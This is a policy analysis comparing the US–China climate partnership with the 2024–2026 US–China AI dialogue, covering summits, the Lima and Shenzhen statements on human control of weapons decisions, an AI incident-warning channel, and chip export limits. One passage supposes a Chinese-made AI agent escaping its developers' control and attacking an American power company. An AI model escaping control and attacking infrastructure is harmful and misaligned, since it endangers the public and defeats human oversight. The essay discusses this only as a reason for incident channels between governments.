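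The two governments also decided to "operationalize" a working group on climate action, according to the text held by the USC US-China Institute. It would cover the energy transition, methane, recycling and efficient use of materials, deforestation, and cooperation between states, provinces and cities. Kerry and Xie had announced the group in Glasgow two years earlier. The formal suspension had lasted only three months, so most of the delay had other causes. CSIS's *What the Sunnylands Statement Means for U.S.-China Climate Cooperation* attributes the lack of progress after Glasgow to the wider rifts between the two countries. Reverse spillover therefore seems to have done more harm through prolonged neglect than through the well-publicized suspension.

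In *US and China Resume Climate Cooperation Ahead of Biden-Xi Meeting* (2023), the World Resources Institute welcomed the restart "after a months-long hiatus". That phrase understates the gap if it is counted from Glasgow, but is fair if counted from the last interruption.

Journalists often credited the statement to the long acquaintance between Kerry and Xie, who had worked together since the Obama years. Both were old enough to see the statement as the end of a career. Their friendship probably helped them restart talks within days of the Bali meeting, whereas defence officials needed another fourteen months. CSIS also describes two years of negotiation behind the statement, and their friendship probably made the failures in that period easier to bear.

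But they were already friends in August 2022, and Beijing suspended their talks anyway. Their friendship stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain why the talks stopped then and started again that autumn. Both happened because of decisions by the two presidents. Stern's friendship with Xie had the same limits a decade earlier.

The channel also continued after Kerry and Xie stepped down. John Podesta and Liu Zhenmin led a meeting of the working group in Washington in May 2024, according to Tsinghua University's *Readout on Meeting of the U.S.-China Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action*. Podesta had helped negotiate the Joint Announcement. Liu was new to the post, but the agenda stayed much as Kerry and Xie had left it.

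Other contacts recovered in the same months. In spring 2023 only 12 return passenger flights a week connected the two countries. Pacific Forum reported that a year or so later there were more flights and working groups, and that the governments were close to renewing their 1979 science and technology agreement. The flights and working groups are better explained by both governments having frightened themselves in 2022 and early 2023 and wanting a calmer year than by climate goodwill.

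### Coal at the summit

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement again. The withdrawal took effect a year later. In January 2026 he announced that the country would also leave the 1992 UN climate convention. Leaving the convention is more serious because only its members can join the Paris Agreement, and lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin the convention without a new Senate vote.

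Little basis remains for official climate cooperation. Many of the experts interviewed in *Steady States (II)*, another NewsChina episode, were pessimistic about work between the national governments during Trump's second term and put their hopes in ports and cities. In September 2024, the port of Yantian in Shenzhen had signed an agreement with the port of Long Beach and California's air quality authorities to promote clean energy. Ports have a practical reason to continue, since ships running on cleaner fuel need a supply at both ends of the voyage.

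The texts from the two countries' 2026 summit include Chinese purchases of American coal. When Stern left Beijing in July 2014, he was wondering whether China would offer to limit its coal use. By 2026 the US administration was leaving the climate convention and had no reason to want climate in the summit documents, and Beijing, as in 2017, had more urgent things to ask for.

The purchases probably matter less for the climate than they appear to. China's emissions depend on how much coal it burns, and that amount hardly changes if American coal replaces coal from Australia or Mongolia. The deal is better evidence of what had become useful for relations. Trump and Xi could use coal to give a summit something positive to announce, as Obama and Xi had used climate targets.

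Relations between the governments also became steadier in 2025 and 2026 without climate cooperation. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 to discuss trade, and the two governments relaunched their AI dialogue in 2026. Silver and Clancy found that favourable American views of China also rose six points in a year, almost entirely because Democrats had warmed to China, while confidence in Trump's handling of China fell. American opinion of China had also improved in 2017, and both times the president had dropped climate cooperation. Opinion could therefore improve without climate cooperation, though this does not show that dropping it caused the improvement.

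### Whether rivalry does more for clean energy

Some Americans had concluded well before this that the partnership was a mistake even as climate policy. In 2021 Andrew Erickson and Gabriel Collins, two China specialists, argued in Foreign Affairs that pressure on Beijing would do more for the climate than partnership. They feared that a government that badly wants a climate deal can be pressed into concessions on other issues, which is the restraint cost again. They wanted the United States and its allies to compete with China in clean technology and tax the carbon in its exports.

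China's record after 2017 gives this argument some support. Cooperation between the presidents had stopped, yet Wagner and Zou saw no sign of China slowing down. It already had more wind and solar capacity than any other country and the largest market for electric cars, and it had just ordered carmakers to sell more vehicles without exhaust emissions. It went on to dominate the manufacture of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, and joint statements with Washington did not drive this expansion.

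Smog, jobs and the wish to import less oil gave China enough reason to build clean energy, and all three were present while the partnership was going well, so it doesn't follow that rivalry caused the boom. The boom shows only that China didn't need cooperation to build clean energy, which is a weaker claim than Erickson and Collins need.

The United States is a better test, because supporters of its largest climate law explicitly cited competition with China as a reason to pass it. Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act on 16 August 2022, eleven days after Beijing suspended the climate talks. It offered hundreds of billions of dollars for clean energy, with extra money for goods made in America. Obama's partnership with Xi had produced nothing on that scale in Congress. But no Republican voted for the law. Fear of falling behind China helped to pass it, yet a Republican Congress repealed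 much of it in July 2025, when both parties were as worried about China as ever.

Critics of the competition argument also point to cost. Manufacturers get better at making solar panels and batteries as they make more of them, and trade barriers can divide the market in which they learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cost of a panel falls by 20 per cent each time total output doubles. In one shared market where output doubles three times, a panel that cost $100 comes down to

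100 × 0.8³ ≈ $51.

If tariffs split the market and each half manages only two doublings, the panel costs $64 in both, a quarter more than in a single market. To remove that difference, rivalry would have to bring enough extra investment for a third doubling on each side, which might happen if both governments spend heavily. In 2024, however, the United States put a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars, which kept cheap ones away from American drivers long before American factories could match the price.

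Competition also helps only where someone can sell the result, such as a better battery. Honest reporting of a country's emissions earns no profit, and plugging methane leaks or replacing the gas in old refrigerators earns little. Governments have relied on agreements for this work. Apart from preparing for Paris, the two most useful things American and Chinese negotiators did together after 2013 were probably the work on HFCs and the methane pledge at Sunnylands.

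## The US–China AI dialogue compared with the climate partnership

In September 2026 the United States and China said they would set up a channel for warning each other when an AI model has begun breaking into other people's computers, and would hold further talks on the risks and benefits of AI (the AI dialogue). A company earns nothing by giving such warnings to a foreign rival, so governments would have to agree to give them, as with methane leaks.

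### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi agreed to talk about AI when they met in California in November 2023. Diplomats and technology officials held the first meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024. By the two governments' own accounts, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions on their industry. The two sides published no joint text.

That July, Beijing suspended its talks with Washington on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Yet on 16 November, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), many observers took this as a sign that the AI talks could extend into "broader strategic domains".

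The Lima statement, in which Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, is the best early candidate for spillover from the AI talks. But the United States was seeking this commitment before those talks began. It had already made the commitment itself, as had Britain and France, and on 2 May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva meeting, a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The AI talks may have given Washington and Beijing somewhere to discuss the idea after the arms-control talks stopped. But Lima was also Biden's last summit with Xi, which gave both presidents a reason to announce something, and the promise was easy to make because neither government wanted to leave the decision to a machine. China did not resume the arms-control talks when it made the promise.

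After Trump took office in January 2025, the two governments never scheduled the planned second round of AI talks. They returned to the subject when Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. On 19 May, a Chinese spokesman said the presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

That spring, the American company Anthropic had alarmed officials in both countries with the limited release of Mythos, a model highly capable of cyberattacks. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of six specialists, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote that Chinese officials at first suspected hype, or a pretext for denying them access. They then began to worry that American firms would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure stayed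 exposed.

The first AI talks under Trump took place in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American one (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September. The next day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet announcing the dialogue and the incident channel.

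Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said on television the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions. They plan a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What each government says it agreed to

The American and Chinese versions have drifted apart since Lima, as the table shows.

| Summit | American version | Chinese version |
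|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump: the leaders discussed possible joint "guardrails" | The leaders agreed to hold government talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", next session by November, and a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue", next session in November, and a channel for incidents |
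| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: human involvement in major military decisions | Xi: AI should always remain under human control |

The September texts, printed together in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in vocabulary. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both countries had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

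The difference over Shenzhen matters more. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention weapons or military decisions. It attributes the sentence about human control to Xi and does not call it an agreement.

Bessent described the agreement in more than one way, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that the technology should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone choosing which truck to hit would fall under the first version and probably not the second. "Involved" is also a weak standard, since an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it would meet it. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen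 noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

Beijing may have accepted Bessent's version in private but preferred a general sentence in public, or Bessent may have read more into a general remark than Xi intended. Either way, the Shenzhen agreement covers more than the 2024 Lima statement but is less well confirmed, because both governments published the same commitment in 2024 and did not this time.

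The two governments also describe the wider relationship differently. After the Beijing summit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) called for "strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". The Chinese list from September adds "respect", which in Chinese diplomacy usually includes deference on Taiwan. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

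Ambiguity had been useful in the climate talks too. The phrase about national circumstances let China accept limits on its emissions without giving up its old principle. Ambiguity is less useful in rules on when a machine may fire, because a commander has to act on one reading of them.

### What the incident channel still lacks

If a Chinese-made AI agent escaped its developers' control and attacked an American power company, Washington might, without a warning, think Beijing had ordered the attack. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two governments to share ways of testing advanced models before release.

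Berkowitz pointed out that the public texts don't specify which incidents would count or what one government would have to tell the other. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that they don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Companies build most of the models, so each government would also need its own companies to report failures quickly. It's unclear whether the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was the November session or whether officials still had to hold one.

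Reporting thresholds matter because a government has good reasons to keep quiet: a warning reveals a weakness, and perhaps what a secret model can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosure does a government 5 units of harm and a dangerous misunderstanding would do it 100. The government gains from giving a warning only if that lowers the chance of a misunderstanding by more than 5 percentage points. An official who isn't sure will be tempted to wait. A rule agreed in advance, such as reporting any loss of control that affects systems abroad, would leave less to that official's judgement.

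### Chip limits three days before the summit

On Monday 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Trump and Xi still met that Thursday, and the Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention chips. If Beijing had followed the doctrine behind Wang Yi's oasis remark, it might have retaliated in the AI talks.

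Bessent insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Kerry had similarly wanted to keep climate separate from other issues, but here Washington was separating one part of AI policy from another.

It was an easy test for two reasons. Xi was hosting the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen and did not want to spoil it, just as in Hangzhou in 2016. Beijing had also shown limited interest in the chips it could still buy. Fudan University writes that, around the May summit, Washington reportedly let about ten Chinese companies buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. The US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese officials fear tampering. By November Bessent was speaking of "a paucity of orders".

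The new limits also suggest that Washington was not holding back much to protect the AI dialogue. An administration determined to protect it would probably have waited until after the summit to impose them. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the chip limits and the unfinished tariff deal would strain the improved relations, so a quarrel over chips may still damage the talks.

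### Tariffs and military hotlines at the same summits

Trump and Xi made other agreements in 2026 that might look like results of cooperation on AI. The main economic agreements were for a Board of Trade, which is to arrange tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and a Board of Investment. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The four checks used for the climate partnership can be applied to these agreements too.

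The trade agreements began before the AI talks resumed. China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026) dates the current tariff truce to talks in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, when the AI talks were dormant. The presidents agreed to set up the two boards in May 2026, at the same summit where they revived the AI talks and four months before He and Bessent held the first session. The AI talks could at most have helped with later steps, such as the two-month extension of the truce that the leaders agreed to in September.

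The negotiators give economic motives. Bessent said the Board of Investment would address American companies' access to the Chinese market and give Chinese companies more predictability. In the DigiChina forum, the sociologist Junmin Wang described both boards as a way to prevent "surprise attacks" in the trade war.

The same officials now handle both trade and AI. Diplomats and technology officials ran the Geneva talks, but in 2026 the two governments moved AI to their trade teams, because those teams already met often and had a fairly stable channel, according to Fudan University. This is spillover by the usual definition, since cooperation on trade made the AI talks easier to restart. But people who hoped AI would anchor the relationship would expect cooperation to spread from AI to other subjects. The climate partnership is a partial parallel, since the State Department had the impression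 that Beijing wanted better relations first and then chose climate.

Nobody yet knows whether the trade agreements would outlast the AI dialogue. After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent announced progress on AI but gave no specifics on trade. If the AI talks had created goodwill, it had not helped the tariff deal by then.

The military items look much like those of 2014 and 2015. The working group on crisis communication first met in 2020, and the talks on safety at sea began in 1998. Officials from the Pentagon and the PLA met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026 and discussed "additional channels" for managing crises, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). At the navies' safety talks in Shanghai on 18–20 November, which overlapped with the Shenzhen summit, officers reviewed how the two sides had followed the air and sea rules,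 which have lasted more than a decade.

According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the Chinese navy said the Shanghai meeting was meant to carry out the leaders' consensus. That points to a common cause. Defence officials ran both meetings, and the published accounts mention no one involved in the AI talks. The AI incident channel and the new memorandum both deal with urgent warnings, so either might serve as a model for the other, but there is no evidence of this so far.

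### How AI differs from climate

People looking for a precedent for the AI dialogue usually choose the nuclear hotline. Berkowitz, for example, mentions the "red telephone" of the Cold War. None of the six contributors to the DigiChina forum mentions the climate partnership. Some writers do use climate as a model for AI, but they choose a different institution. In the Financial Times in October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, two technology executives, called for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises the science for governments. They wanted a shared understanding of the risks, which doesn't require the United States and China to become friendlier.

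The climate partnership is still a closer precedent than a hotline for the hope that the AI dialogue could become a basis for wider cooperation, because hotlines are meant only to prevent accidents. Cooperation on AI differs from cooperation on climate in how much trust it needs, how easily outsiders can check promises, and how close it is to military rivalry. Domestic politics, the people involved and the pace of change also differ.

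A climate pledge needs little trust because a country that keeps it loses little if the other cheats. Some AI promises are different. Suppose each government promised not to train models above a certain level of ability. A government that kept its word while its rival cheated would fall behind, and would suffer a loss *l*. As before, let *c* be the cost of keeping the promise, *b* the benefit at home, *g* the gain if both comply, and *p* the estimated chance that the other side will. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if *b* + *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* is at least *c*, which means

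*p* ≥ (*c* − *b* + *l*) / (*g* + *l*).

With the invented values used for climate (*c* = 10, *b* = 8, *g* = 20) and no loss from the other side's cheating (*l* = 0), the government needs to think there's at least a 10 per cent chance that the other side will comply. If *l* is 20, it needs to think the chance is at least 55 per cent.

The two governments have so far avoided promises like that. Neither gives up much by exchanging testing methods, and a government that keeps humans in charge of nuclear weapons doesn't become weaker if its rival fails to do the same. The current AI agreements therefore need about as little trust as the climate pledges did, and are about as unlikely to build it.

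Compliance is harder to check for AI than for climate. Analysts can estimate a country's emissions from fuel sales, customs records and satellites, even if its government doesn't cooperate. But nobody outside a headquarters can see whether an officer weighed a strike or simply accepted a program's recommendation. Chips are much easier to count because they are physical goods. Fudan University calls trade in advanced chips the most "readily verifiable" test of both sides' sincerity, but the two governments are also fighting over chips.

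Military rivalry barely affected the climate work. The PLA usually treated climate as an economic matter, whereas both militaries want AI for their own use. Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Because AI has military uses, officials discussing it could easily move on to military safety, but they also know that an unguarded answer might help an adversary.

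The AI dialogue has one clear advantage over the climate partnership in American politics, which is that a president of each party has supported it. Trump abandoned climate cooperation in both his terms, but he restarted the AI talks that Biden had begun. He is still wary of limits on AI. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). A House committee has also advanced a bill to bring allies into tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

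China's government is divided as well. Lee describes security officials who distrust American chips and others who want AI companies to have the computing power they need. Smog helped the climate partnership by giving millions of people in Chinese cities a daily reason to want less coal. The danger of a rogue AI model is probably still too abstract for most people to put similar pressure on Beijing.

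Both projects have depended heavily on a few people. Stern and Xie had years to learn what the other could accept, but they had no authority over warships or hackers. Bessent and He Lifeng have less shared experience of AI but much more power. They can offer something on tariffs while discussing AI, whereas Stern and Xie couldn't have carried goodwill into other subjects this way. But the AI dialogue has no full-time champion. David Sacks finished his term as the White House's AI adviser in March 2026 and became co-chair of a presidential advisory council. His departure helped make Bessent the main American voice on the talks, which he handles alongside trade and the rest of the Treasury's business.

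The presidents matter even more, and they have been meeting unusually often. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the new working groups as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (quoted in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). The climate partnership also had working groups, and many of their projects continued after 2017 without influencing the rest of the relationship.

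AI also changes far faster than the climate does. Obama and Xi could set targets for 2025 and 2030 and leave officials years to meet them. The AI dialogue went 28 months without a session between the Geneva and New York meetings, and a list of dangerous AI abilities drawn up in Geneva would probably have been badly out of date by the New York meeting. Fast change also makes the leading country reluctant to stop. According to a Stanford report cited by Fudan University, the best American model was ahead of the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on a well-known comparison in March 2026. With so small a lead, either government could imagine that a few months of restraint would decide the race.

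However, rapid advances in AI may create fear that climate change never did. Beijing took AI risk more seriously within weeks of the Mythos release, and no single event in the climate talks had a similar effect.

### The case that AI talks will spread further

Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, comes closest to arguing for a wide role. He wrote in the DigiChina forum that Mythos should inspire "guardrails, crisis channels, and defensive cooperation", not just more export controls. He wanted Washington to consider helping China use powerful models to defend its critical infrastructure. The Fudan analysis, by Zhang Ao, Yu Yue and Li Ziyi, is more cautious about the near term, but it also expects the governments to start with practical common interests and expand their areas of agreement.

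There is a good argument for this optimism. Each government fears harm to its own banks, networks and power stations, possibly within months, so it has a selfish reason to cooperate even without trust. AI also affects hacking, biological weapons and military command, so two governments that want to control its dangers will have to discuss those subjects. Unlike the climate negotiators, the people in these talks have enough authority to make agreements on some of them.

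Part of this wider reach comes only from how the topics are defined. If He and Bessent agreed on how to respond to AI-driven cyberattacks, their agreement would cover both AI and hacking, so calling it spillover would count it twice. The Lima and Shenzhen statements likewise stayed within AI, extending cooperation to its military uses, much as work on HFCs extended from one climate forum to another. To serve as a basis for wider cooperation, the AI dialogue would have to help with something other than AI, such as the suspended arms-control talks or encounters between warships.

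Fear also doesn't always produce cooperation. The same worry about Mythos that led Beijing to join the talks gives it a reason to build an equally powerful model as soon as possible. Lee expects China to pursue guardrails and rapid deployment at the same time.

### The case that they will spread less

Climate cooperation was mostly about things neither government wanted to withhold from the other. AI is one of the main areas in which they compete, and each wants to learn more than it reveals. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former American officials defend the talks because they give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a reasonable argument for an American audience, but a Chinese official who reads it will conclude that he should say as little as possible.

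The sceptics' other main argument concerns what the governments have chosen to discuss. Bessent said in May that the aim was to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The Fudan paper notes that this turns attention away from military competition and from limits on the two states. Beijing and Washington can agree about terrorists without giving up anything, as they did when they agreed to act against foreign fighters in 2014. Success there would be little evidence of whether the two governments could restrain themselves.

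Liu's account of the Beijing summit supports the sceptics, since two governments that disagree about what stability means may also disagree about what their AI promises require. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) says the September summit left Taiwan and technology competition unresolved, which also supports the sceptics. Junmin Wang thought the new economic boards might protect the trade truce without building trust or making either side more reliable. The same could be true of an AI channel run by the same people.

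The climate record supports the sceptics, who doubt that cooperation spreads. The partnership had easier conditions in most respects, with promises that were easy to make, two years of good results and little military rivalry, yet it produced no clear case of spillover outside climate policy. The AI dialogue's main advantage is that He and Bessent can make trades across subjects. But such trades may make progress on one subject conditional on concessions in another, instead of building goodwill. Beijing could offer progress on AI in return for relaxed chip limits, and withdraw the offer if Washington refused.

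### Aiming only to survive

A third view is that the AI dialogue should aim to still be running when something goes wrong, and doesn't need to improve other parts of the relationship. Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Junmin Wang similarly values the economic boards for making it harder for either government to break the truce on a whim.

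Keeping the AI dialogue going is a demanding aim. Beijing has repeatedly shut channels to Washington during disputes, including military and climate talks in August 2022 and arms-control talks in July 2024. The AI talks lapsed in 2025 without any dispute over AI, because a new administration didn't schedule the next round. A channel that closes in a crisis is unavailable when it's most needed. An incident channel open on 90 per cent of days would be available for about nine in ten serious incidents if they happened at random, but for only half of them if the other half happened during the disputes that had closed it.

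This view also has a difficulty, because officials can keep a channel alive by never using it for anything awkward. The defence ministries' telephone link has existed since 2008, but neither side has to answer. Regular small exchanges, such as test messages, reports of minor failures and joint reviews of how a warning was handled, would help because staff who have dealt with many routine messages will be less likely to misread an alarming one. Kelly and colleagues' phrase about a habit fits this better than the comparison with a red telephone, which people imagine using only in an emergency.

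Running the AI talks through the trade teams makes the talks frequent but also exposes them to the trade dispute. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington had stripped down the G20's agenda and was treating the summit mainly as a setting for the two presidents to meet. Tariff cuts and the future of the truce are on their agenda. The truce's two-month extension runs out in January, and if the presidents can't agree on another, He and Bessent will have to argue over tariffs while keeping the AI channel open.
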